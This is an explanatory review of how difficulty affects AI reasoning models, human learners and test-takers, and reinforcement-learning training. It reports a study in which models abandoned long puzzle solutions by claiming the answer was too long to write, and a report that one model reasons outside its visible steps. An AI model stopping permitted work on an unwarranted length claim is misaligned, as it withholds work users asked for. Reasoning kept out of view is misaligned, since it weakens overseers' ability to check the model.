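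An AI system should be allowed to write code if the test is meant to show whether it can solve the puzzle for a user, but not if the test is meant to show whether it can follow a procedure for hundreds of steps without help. The original paper's title and conclusions went beyond both questions to whether the models' reasoning was real, which four puzzles can't settle.

### Later models

Marcus welcomed the Apple results in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, as evidence that reasoning models still can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training. He accepted that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. In 2026, he cited a Tufts University study of robot-control models as further support. The best of these models solved a three-block version of the puzzle 34% of the time, compared with 95% for a hybrid that included a conventional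 planning program. With four blocks, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the other models never did. The study is only indirect evidence about the leading language models, because robot-control models are quite different.

Newer language models did better on similar puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four, at five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both handled River Crossing at levels where the other models often failed.

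Success still dropped as the puzzles got harder, most steeply between levels 3 and 4. The ranking of the models also changed from puzzle to puzzle. At level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. GPT-5 Pro was by far the best at Boolean satisfiability, a logic puzzle, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Rubik's Cube at level 6. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved Sudoku at the first level, and no model solved it at higher levels.

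Utsho and colleagues' levels are meant to represent similar demands across puzzles, so their thresholds can't be compared directly with Apple's disk counts. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, which are much stronger than GPT-5 Pro. The puzzle size at which a model fails is best treated as specific to that model at that time.

### Why would effort fall on harder puzzles?

A model may use fewer thinking tokens because it has changed its method. In the early replication, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped working through individual moves on puzzles with more than about seven disks. Instead, it described the puzzle, stated the algorithm and went straight to the answer. Measured in thinking tokens, this counts as a drop in effort, even if the answer is longer than before.

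Training could have a similar effect. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding reasoning that leads to a correct answer. If a model never solves a problem, its long and short attempts both go unrewarded, so training on that problem doesn't encourage longer attempts. The usual length of its reasoning may therefore come from problems it could solve. This explanation is plausible, but the Apple experiments didn't test it.

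A third possibility is that models misjudge how much room they have to write an answer. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six models, using 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with 2 to 12 disks. Other language models searched the working for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. The researchers call this behaviour "context anxiety", a name that describes what the models wrote and needn't imply any feeling.

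They classified 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's as giving up in this way, compared with only 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, attempts with such statements were about 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. Those that succeeded used about 2,300 more tokens.

Some of these statements were correct, however. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that a move takes about 25 tokens in their format for Claude models, so a 12-disk solution would need about 102,000 tokens. Both Claude models had a limit of 64,000, so the solution would not have fit if a model that declined to write it out had tried.

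The evidence that misjudgement causes models to give up is also limited. Models that complained about length overestimated the tokens in their answers by 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates only after the model had answered, so the estimates don't show what it expected beforehand. The method for detecting complaints also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the attempts in which human readers found none, and it missed a fifth of the real ones.

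A training experiment is a better test of whether giving up hides real ability. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the reasoning from correct solutions that contained no complaints about length. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers.

| Test | Before training | After training | Trained on all correct solutions |
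|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Shortest path on a 5-by-5 grid | 1 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

With seven disks, the share of attempts with complaints about length fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only one more puzzle. This suggests that many of the puzzles it had given up on were too hard for it. The gain on the grid puzzle was larger, but a model trained on all correct solutions, including those with complaints, improved almost as much.

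Effort doesn't always fall when a model is failing. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' River Crossing tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most tokens on the puzzles it solved least often. When the researchers had two copies of the model solve the Tower of Hanoi together, success dropped from four disks onwards, but token use stayed high. The two copies often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. In their other Hanoi experiment, total token use was a misleading measure of effort because each trial ended at the first mistake. A model that failed early used few tokens overall, even if it used many on each step. The average number of tokens per request avoids this problem, and it also rose with difficulty and then fell.

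Counts of written tokens may also capture less of a model's effort than they used to. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model does some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. A tester who counted only the visible tokens would miss that reasoning.

### Mistakes on easy items

Some of the models Apple tested did much better on certain long puzzles than on shorter ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed at the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had little practice with larger River Crossing puzzles because examples are rare on the web. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which studies small models trained on the same four puzzles, lists two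 properties besides length that limit what a model can learn: how many moves are possible at each step and how local their effects are. As with METR's task lengths, a dip in the success curve may only mean that solution length leaves out part of what makes a task hard for a model.

In 2024, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others, who later worked on ADeLe, published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. They tested several generations of GPT, Llama and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, with items graded by how hard people find them. The models succeeded less often on harder items. Larger models had improved mainly on the hard items and still failed on some easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could trust every answer. Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor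 guide to those of current models.

Models are also more likely to get an easy question wrong when its wording resembles that of a well-known, harder question. Suppose a farmer wants to cross a river with a goat, in a boat that holds them both. One trip is enough, but a model whose training data contained many copies of the puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage may still give that puzzle's seven-trip solution.

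People face a similar trap in the Stroop test, where they must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and their habit of reading gets in the way. Allan (2026) reported in June, in *New study reveals top AI models completely fail classic 'Stroop' psychological attention*, that leading AI models also failed the test.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test for this kind of weakness. According to Levytam (2026) in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, it checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when a tester repeats them or changes them slightly. Repetition is essential for measuring rare failures.

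## Mice, students and the claim that performance peaks at moderate challenge

The reasoning models in the Apple study used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, and then fewer. Many psychology textbooks draw a curve of the same shape for people, with performance peaking at a moderate level of stress or challenge. They usually credit a 1908 experiment on mice. But the mice learned fastest on the easiest task, and later research on students and test takers gives little reason to think that people score best on moderately difficult items.

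### Forty mice

In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) trained 40 mice to tell a white box from a black one. Each mouse made ten choices every morning and got an electric shock if it started to enter the black box. The boxes often swapped sides, so the mouse had to learn the colour rather than the position. Training continued until the mouse made no mistakes for three days in a row, and its score was the number of choices it had made before those three days. The experiment therefore measured how fast mice learned a task rather than how well they performed one they already knew.

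Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and the difficulty of the task, which they set by changing how much the two boxes differed in brightness.

| Task | Shock strengths tried | Mice per strength | Strength with fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5, from 135 to 420 units | 4 | 420 |
| Medium | 3, at about 125, 300 and 500 units | 4 | About 300 |
| Difficult | 4, from 135 to 420 units | 2 | 195 |

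Yerkes and Dodson had expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until the shocks became harmful. On the medium task, mice needed 80 choices on average with the middle shock and more with the strong one. With the weak shock, only one mouse in four had learned the task after 200 choices. On the easy task, the strongest shock worked best. They concluded that the best shock strength falls as the task gets harder.

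Part of this pattern may come from the shock strengths they chose. They tried nothing between 300 and 500 units on the medium task, so the best strength for that task could have been 420, the same as on the easy task. They admitted they might have missed the best value, but doubted it because of their experience with more than 200 other mice. They also stopped at 420 units on the easy task to avoid injuring the mice, so learning might have slowed at 500 there too. The easy and difficult tasks make the cleanest comparison because they shared a calibrated range of shocks, but the difficult task had only two mice at each strength.

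In Yerkes and Dodson's experiment, the harder it was to tell the boxes apart, the more slowly the mice learned, so performance did not peak at moderate difficulty. The inverted U appeared only when they varied the strength of the shock and kept the difficulty the same.

### How shocks turned into challenge

The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen traced the history of this result in 1994 and returned to it in *En artikkel for alle årstider* (2017), where he points out that psychologists in 1908 had no concept of arousal, the general state of alertness that the law is now supposed to describe. Few researchers cited the mouse experiment until the 1950s. Donald Hebb then proposed that people do best at a middle level of arousal, without mentioning Yerkes and Dodson, while Hans Eysenck used their result to support a theory of personality. Textbooks merged the two ideas into one curve and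 named it the Yerkes-Dodson law. Writers on management later applied it to the demands of a job, and by then the horizontal axis had changed from electric shock to challenge.

In *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) object that the single curve leaves out half of the original finding, that strong arousal does not harm performance on easy tasks. They cite a 1950s test in which P. L. Broadhurst trained rats to escape from under water. The most strongly motivated rats learned quickly on an easy version of the task, but rats with intermediate motivation did best on a harder version. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* lists further replications in cats, rats and people.

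Other researchers are more doubtful. Teigen reports that Günther Bäumler reanalysed the original mouse data in 1994 and found doubtful support for the law. The Learning Scientists' *Yerkes-Dodson* says that very few studies of people find the curve, and that far more find that performance simply falls as stress rises. But many studies of stress at work include hardly anyone under too little stress, so they could not have found the rising side of the curve even if it exists.

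*Arousal, anxiety, and performance* (2003) found an inverted U in people, with the best results at 60–70% of maximum arousal. The curve explained about 13% of the variation in performance. But the task was simple, and based on the mouse experiment, more arousal should improve performance on simple tasks. The result supports Hebb's version of the law and counts somewhat against the original.

A law this flexible is hard to test. Teigen found that writers had applied it to punishment, drive, anxiety and stress on one axis, and to learning, memory, coping and efficiency on the other. A supporter can explain better performance under more stress by saying that the people studied were on the rising side of the curve, and worse performance by saying that they were on the falling side. The psychologist Peter Hancock joked that the curve could explain any data set. A fair test needs at least three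 levels of arousal and an advance prediction of where performance will peak.

Criticism has had little effect on how people use the law. Teigen meant the title of the 1994 history, "A law for all seasons", as a joke, but many researchers then cited the paper as proof that the law was well established. The share of correct citations fell as the total grew past 200. In 2026, *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* still described a single inverted U as a central regularity in research on arousal.

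Strong arousal probably harms performance more on hard tasks than on easy ones. This helps in understanding a frightened student, but a teacher or tester can't use it to decide how hard the questions should be.

### Theories of motivation and difficulty

Several theories of human motivation deal with difficulty directly. They seem to contradict each other, partly because each one predicts something different.

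| Theory | What it predicts | How that changes with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation | Wish to take on a task | Greatest when success and failure are equally likely |
| Flow | Absorption and enjoyment | Greatest when challenge matches skill |
| Brehm's motivational intensity theory | Effort | Rises until success seems impossible or not worth the effort, then drops |
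| Locke and Latham's goal-setting theory | Performance | Rises with the difficulty of the goal, up to the limit of ability or commitment |

John Atkinson published his theory in 1957. He assumed that people take more pride in a success the less likely it was, so he set the value of succeeding at 1 − P, where P is the chance of success. The pull of a task is then

motivation = M × P × (1 − P)

where M is the strength of the person's wish to achieve. The pull is 0.25M at even odds and only 0.09M when P is 10% or 90%. P(1−P) is also the formula for item information in the one-parameter model. There it follows from the statistics, but here it rests on an assumption about pride.

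In an early experiment by Atkinson, students competing for a small cash prize worked hardest when their odds of winning were moderate. His theory also predicts that people who fear failure more than they want success will avoid even odds and choose very easy or very hard tasks. That prediction has held up less well, since anxious people still tend to prefer moderate difficulty, though less strongly. Yaacov Trope offered another explanation in 1975. When he separated a task's difficulty from how much it would reveal about a person's ability, people chose the revealing tasks. They may prefer even odds because they learn more about their ability from the result, which is also why test designers prefer them.

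Flow is Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete absorption in an activity. His theory predicts boredom when a task is too easy for a person's skill and anxiety when it is too hard. People tend to report more flow when challenge and skill are balanced, but Engeser and Rheinberg found in 2008 that the link depends on the person and on how important the activity is. If balance is what matters, an adaptive test, which chooses items to suit each person's ability, should produce more flow than a fixed one. *I will probably fail*, a 2014 study of 174 German secondary-school students, found no difference in flow between the two kinds of test.

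Jack Brehm's theory starts from the idea that people don't waste effort. Suppose someone thinks a prize is worth at most 20 minutes' work. They will put 5 minutes into a puzzle that needs 5 and 20 into one that needs 20, but give up almost at once on a puzzle that needs 30. Effort therefore peaks at the hardest level that is still possible and worthwhile, which may be far from the middle. A bigger prize raises the level at which people give up but doesn't change how much effort they put into the 5-minute puzzle.

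Richter, Friedrich and Gendolla tested this in 2008 with a memory task at four levels of difficulty. Signs of effort in the heart and blood pressure rose over the first three levels and were low at the fourth, which was impossible. These signs measure effort only indirectly, because the heart also responds to other things. The theory is also harder to test when people can't tell in advance how difficult a task is. It does not imply that performance peaks along with effort, since people can try harder on harder items and still get fewer of them right.

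In 2002, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham summarized decades of research on goals. People given specific, hard goals performed better than people told to do their best, by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations in the meta-analyses Locke and Latham cited. Performance levelled off or fell only when people reached the limit of their ability or stopped caring about the goal. Locke and Latham saw this as evidence against Atkinson's claim that performance peaks when the chance of success is 50%.

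Hard goals can backfire. In a 1989 study, Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman found that giving trainees goals on a simulated air-traffic-control task hurt their performance while they were still learning the basics. In a later experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, people who had narrowly missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results. Goal-setting theory is also about how hard the goal is, not how hard each question is. Asking a student to solve 20 sums instead of 10 makes the goal harder but leaves each sum as easy as before, so the research doesn't show that harder questions bring higher scores.

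### When people get half the items wrong

Adaptive tests are a good place to look for effects of difficulty, because they usually aim for a 50% success rate for everyone. Kimura (2017), in *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives*, reports that many people feel discouraged after an adaptive test. Early supporters had expected people to like these tests, because easy items would no longer bore strong students and impossible ones would no longer discourage weak students. But most strong students are used to getting far more than half of the answers right.

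On average, adaptive and fixed tests feel about the same to the people taking them. Akhtar (2024), in *Assessing Fluid Reasoning with Computerized Adaptive Testing*, combined 11 studies of anxiety and motivation and found an advantage for adaptive tests of 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.17). The individual studies ranged from 0.79 in favour of adaptive tests to 0.44 against. Adaptive tests that aimed for a higher success rate had a larger advantage over fixed tests, 0.22, but only two studies had tried this.

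People may like a test only because it is easy. Wuensch, Frenzel and colleagues, in *Enjoyable for some, stressful for others?* (2025), gave 89 people both an adaptive and a fixed test of numerical reasoning. Participants reported more joy and pride, and less anger, anxiety and frustration, on whichever test seemed easier to them. Whether the test was adaptive made no difference to these feelings, but skin measurements showed more arousal during the adaptive test.

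People's impressions of a test can also differ from their effort on it. Akhtar randomly assigned 286 people to an adaptive or a fixed reasoning test. The fixed-test group believed they had got more answers right, but response times suggested that the adaptive-test group had tried harder. People may try less on items that are much too hard than on items they have an even chance of getting right. Wuensch and colleagues cite a study in which people reported less effort and more boredom when the items were too difficult for them.

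There is less evidence on scores, and most of it suggests that the effect is small. Aas and Leithe describe a study by Ling and colleagues in which middle-school students did about equally well on adaptive and fixed mathematics tests. In *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing*, 1,432 Dutch medical students took both kinds of test, and their scores correlated at 0.83. This shows that the two tests ranked students similarly, but the correlation would be just as high if the adaptive test had lowered everyone's score by the same amount. The students found the adaptive test harder, but most of those who answered a questionnaire said they had persisted.

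Challenge may hurt some students' performance more than others'. Ortner and Caspers found that the type of test affected scores more among anxious students, and that students did better on an adaptive test when someone first explained how it chose the items. A student who doesn't know that the items get harder after right answers may take the difficulty as a sign of failure. In the 1987 experiment *Self-Adapted Testing*, people who chose the difficulty of each item got higher ability estimates than people who took a fixed easy or fixed hard test.

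Practice differs from testing, but moderate difficulty has no clear advantage there either. Aas and Leithe describe a six-week experiment by Jansen in which schoolchildren practised arithmetic at an easy, medium or difficult level. Only the easy group improved more than children in a control group. This result doesn't prove that easy practice was better than medium practice, because it doesn't compare the two directly.

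### Paying people to try

If low motivation lowers test scores, paying people for right answers should raise them. For years, the main evidence for this was *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of experiments on 46 samples with 2,008 people in total. It found that rewards raised IQ scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQ and 0.26 in the others. Large rewards seemed to work far better than small ones.

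One of the experiments was by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist whom a government inquiry had found guilty of fabricating other results. According to RIOT IQ's *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (2025), Breuning's paper supplied almost a quarter of the data and reported unusually large effects. After a journal retracted that paper, Duckworth and colleagues redid their analysis without it. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) reports that the effect was smaller but still statistically significant. But all four of their checks now showed strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones. Correcting for this bias reduced the effect to 0.16, or about 2.4 IQ points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Duckworth and colleagues retracted their article in May 2025.

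The article's other study, of 251 adolescent boys, did not have this fault. Observers watched videos of the boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard they tried. Boys with higher ratings had higher scores and did better later in life. But a boy may look more motivated because he is solving the problems, so the ratings can't show that effort caused the scores.

Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, tried to get around this problem by asking people before the test, rather than after it, how hard they would try. In two experiments, with 500 and 1,237 adults, half of the participants could earn £2 by beating their earlier score on a paper-folding test. The offer raised the effort they said they would put in. Bates estimated the effect of effort on scores, which is roughly the gain in scores from the offer divided by the gain in effort. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.04 in the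 first experiment and 0.27 in the second, neither significantly different from zero.

Bates's conclusion that effort does not raise cognitive scores is too strong, because the confidence interval in the second experiment, −0.07 to 0.62, included quite large effects. The participants also came from a website that records the quality of their work, so many were probably trying already. In an earlier set of large experiments, Bates and Gilles Gignac found that paying participants raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations, with no sign that larger payments worked better.

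Schoolchildren taking a test that doesn't count have less reason to try. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave high-school students in the United States and Shanghai 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international school test. Just before the test, some of the American students received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for each question they didn't answer correctly. The students in Shanghai got a similar offer. The offers came too late for anyone to study, so any gain had to come from effort during the test.

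The American students attempted more questions, especially near the end, and got more right. The scores in Shanghai didn't change. Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the same extra effort across the United States would add 22 to 24 points to its PISA score, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 100, enough to have moved the country from 36th to 19th in 2012. The students came from only a few schools, so the national figure is speculative. But the experiment shows that a modest difference in effort can distort a comparison between groups, even if it barely changes the ranking within each group.

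For willing adults, the best estimates of the effect of payment range from zero to about 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 IQ points. The American students gained slightly more. Low motivation could lower scores more among people who see no reason to try, but the strongest evidence for this was the retracted figure of 0.94, and Gignac (2018) notes that only two of the 46 samples in that analysis were of adults. When a test decides a job or a university place, most people already have a good reason to try, so payment should add little.

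How a test uses rewards may also matter. Ordinary scoring gives a correct answer the same credit whether the person guessed or was certain. In *Gender, confidence, and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) paid people to report truthfully how confident they were in each answer. They found that both the payment and the confidence reports affected measured intelligence, particularly for women.

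### What test designers do about it

Designers of intelligence tests have long tried to keep test-takers motivated. Duckworth and colleagues note that the tests run from easy items to hard ones to keep up morale, and that examiners have instructions to encourage a child who wants to give up.

The designer of an adaptive test can aim for a success rate above 50%, but the test then needs more items to be equally precise. The number follows from the formula for item information, P(1−P), where P is the success rate. Akhtar cites a calculation that a standard error of 0.2 requires 100 items at a 50% success rate, 104 at 60% and 119 at 70%. By the same formula, it would require about 156 at 80% and 278 at 90%. Aiming for 60 or 70% therefore makes a test more pleasant with relatively few extra items, and one study that Akhtar cites found that the extra items didn't make the test take longer.

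Another option is to mix in a few very easy items. If people have a 90% chance of getting every fifth item right and a 50% chance on the others, they will get 58% right overall, and the test will need about 15% more items to be as precise as one with every item at 50%. Setting every item at 58% would require less than 3% more. Very easy items are therefore an inefficient way to raise the success rate, although they give people a break and can reveal careless mistakes. Letting people go back and change their answers also seems to reduce anxiety, but typically adds 37–61% to the testing time.

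Designers can also look for people who have stopped trying. *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* describes evidence that effort falls over the course of a test. Computer-based tests record how long each answer takes, so the program can flag an answer as a rapid guess if it took less time than reading the question would. It can then show a message asking the person to slow down, or leave the answer out of the score.

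Suppose a student takes 40 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and a difficulty of 0. The student works properly on 30, gets 15 of them right, and guesses the other 10, getting two or three right by luck. The score is about 44%, and the ability estimate under the one-parameter model is −0.25. Excluding the guesses raises the score to 50% and the ability estimate to 0, but it also raises the standard error from 0.32 to 0.37 because fewer answers count.

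This correction assumes that the student would have done about as well on the skipped questions as on the rest. If students guess mainly when a question looks too hard, leaving those answers out makes them look more able than they are. Flagging fast answers as guesses can also catch a few students who knew the answer, and it misses those who answer slowly without trying.

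## Training problems solved about half the time: a peak that needs no motivation

The case that moderate difficulty is best is stronger for learning than for test scores. With many machine-learning methods, the learner improves most by working on moderately difficult problems, though its chance of solving a problem does not peak there. This follows from the math of how the learner updates itself, so it would hold even for a system that never feels bored or discouraged.

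### The 85% rule

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, worked out the best training difficulty for a simple learner that chooses between two answers, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Each example has a signal of strength Δ, which is large when the task is easy. The learner perceives the signal plus random noise, and makes an error when the noise outweighs the signal. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the learner's precision is β = 1/σ, then

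error rate = F(−βΔ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The error rate is therefore the tail of the bell curve beyond βΔ.

The learner improves by gradient descent, which means taking small steps in whatever direction lowers the error rate fastest. The speed of learning depends on how much a little more precision would reduce the error rate:

speed ∝ Δ × p(βΔ)

Here p is the height of the bell curve. On very hard examples Δ is near zero, and more precision hardly helps because there is almost no signal to detect. On very easy ones p(βΔ) is near zero, because the learner makes few errors that precision could fix. To find the peak, set the derivative with respect to Δ to zero. For a bell curve this gives

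p(βΔ) × (1 − (βΔ)²) = 0

so βΔ = 1. Learning is fastest when the signal is exactly as strong as the noise, and the error rate is then 15.87%, or about 85% correct.

| Precision × signal | Error rate | Speed of learning, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 73% |
| 1 | 16% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 80% |
| 2 | 2% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5% |

The peak is broad, so training several points away from 85% accuracy loses little. Keeping the difficulty fixed is a bigger mistake. As the learner's precision grows, the signal must weaken to keep the product of the two at 1. Precision grows with the square root of training time if the error rate is held constant, but only with the square root of the logarithm of training time if the difficulty is held constant.

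Wilson and colleagues tested the rule in simulations. In one, a small neural network learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even while a program held its training accuracy at a chosen level between 70% and 95%. The network did best on new images when that level was about 85%.

The exact figure depends on the noise, and two noise distributions with heavier tails than the bell curve give 82% and 75%. These figures are for two-choice tasks, where guessing gets 50%, so they don't carry over to open-ended problems. Wilson and colleagues also left open what happens with more than two categories, or when a learner updates from a batch of examples at once, as language models do. Some learners have no best difficulty at any given moment. For example, an ideal Bayesian learner with a perfect memory reaches the same conclusions from a set of examples whatever order they come in. The rule comes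 from theory and simulation, so it doesn't show that students learn best when they get 85% of answers right.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Developers train many reasoning models with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, often eight, and a program marks every attempt 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

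advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

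When the model's success rate on a problem is p, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed is, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out,

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The size of the update also depends on how evenly a mixed group splits. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update's size is proportional to the standard deviation of the marks, which is largest when half the attempts succeed. The last column below applies their formula to the simplest case, where nothing else affects its size.

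| Success rate | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Average update, relative to a success rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 45% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 25% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 6% |

Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. The average update is then proportional to p(1−p), the same formula as item information, so it also peaks when p is one half.

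Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be wasted because the attempts would be all correct or all wrong. More attempts per problem would help, but hard problems need many more. Getting 95% of the signal of a very large group takes 11 attempts when the success rate is 50% and 69 when it is 5%.

One remedy is to throw away the unanimous groups and draw new problems until the batch is full, so that every group gives a signal. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced this, reports that training reached the same performance faster. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this removes most hard problems from training, and gives them more attempts instead. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that discarding groups limited accuracy after about 75 steps and used more computing.

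### Are medium problems the best ones to train on?

Several experiments have tested this directly, and their results seem to conflict at first. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models only on problems they were currently solving in 30–70% of attempts. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with this filter and 26.3% without it. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.8% with the filter and 39.6% without it. Filters that removed only the easiest or only the hardest problems did slightly worse than no filter.

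*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also found the largest gains from medium problems and smaller but stable gains from easy ones. Problems the model had failed in all eight trial attempts helped least, and training on a single such problem sometimes made the model much worse. When successes are that rare, a lucky correct answer gets a large advantage. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with the number 40 and no reasoning, and the checker marked it right.

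Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models on a tenth of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selected in four different ways. The table shows the gain in test accuracy and how often the groups were mixed during training.

| Problems used | Qwen3-4B: gain | Mixed groups | Llama-3.1-8B: gain | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
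| Easiest | 3.5 points | 4% | 36.5 points | 21% |
| Medium | 26.7 | 25% | 39.4 | 42% |
| Random | 29.5 | 19% | 39.4 | 39% |
| Hardest | 34.2 | 34% | 40.3 | 55% |

The hardest tenth of GSM8K was only moderately hard for these models, since they solved some of those problems some of the time. They soon answered the easiest problems correctly every time. So both results fit the arithmetic, and most of the disagreement is over what to call "hard". But mixed groups don't fully explain the gains, because for Qwen3-4B, random problems gave fewer mixed groups than medium ones but a larger gain.

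Pikus and colleagues add that only the model trained on the hardest problems improved on AIME 2025, from 33% to 40%, a gain of one question on a 15-question test. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal found in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* that still smaller models trained on only the easier problems were as accurate as those trained on all the problems, even on the hardest tier.

A problem's difficulty also changes as the model learns. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Of the 270 problems that the model solved about half the time at the start, only 56 were still in that range at the end. They then compared ways of choosing problems. All but the first two re-estimated difficulty during training.

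| Training problems | Test accuracy, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| All, no selection | 64.4% |
| Easy to hard, in an order fixed at the start | 65.2% |
| Always 3–5 successes in 8 attempts | 64.5% |
| In stages, up to 2–4 successes in 8 | 65.9% |
| The same, then 1–3 successes in 8 | 64.1% |

Training only on the middle band worked no better than not selecting problems at all, even though problems in that band produce the largest update at each step. The largest updates evidently don't produce the best final model. The differences are small and come from one model and one benchmark, but staged training beat the fixed middle band in all three runs, and its results got worse in all three when it moved on to the hardest band.

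### Gains that stay near the trained difficulty

A model's average score doesn't show where on the difficulty scale it has improved. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, examined this for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers instead of making its own attempts. They used the one-parameter model to estimate the difficulty of each item in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 language models, and sorted the items by difficulty into ten equal bins. Then they trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

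Neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved scores across the whole difficulty range. Gains were largest in bins close to the trained one and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy items, but the benefit had faded by the middle of the range. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered scores on easy items. On school mathematics, however, gains spread moderately well in the Qwen models, though not in the Llama ones.

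Kordi and colleagues cite earlier work with more optimistic results, including a 2024 paper by Hase and others in which training on easy data worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data. They suspect that such papers sorted items by human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, which in their own data had little relation to difficulty for models. A weakness of their own design is that four of the six benchmarks have fewer than 1,400 items, so each bin holds only about 75 to 130. Training on so few examples may not improve a model much at anything, and scores on such small bins are noisy. The pattern is more convincing on MMLU-Pro, where each bin has about 1,200 items.

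Reinforcement learning can produce the same unevenness. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They counted a test problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeded. After 512 steps on hard problems only, the model solved slightly more problems than before on two of three benchmarks and slightly fewer on the third. After 512 steps on easy problems, it solved fewer than before on all three.

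They then continued the hard training to 2,048 steps. The overall score fell because the model was failing problems it used to solve, even though it was solving more and more of the problems it had never solved before training. A rerun of the untrained model would also have solved a few of these problems by luck, but luck wouldn't produce a steady rise over the course of training.

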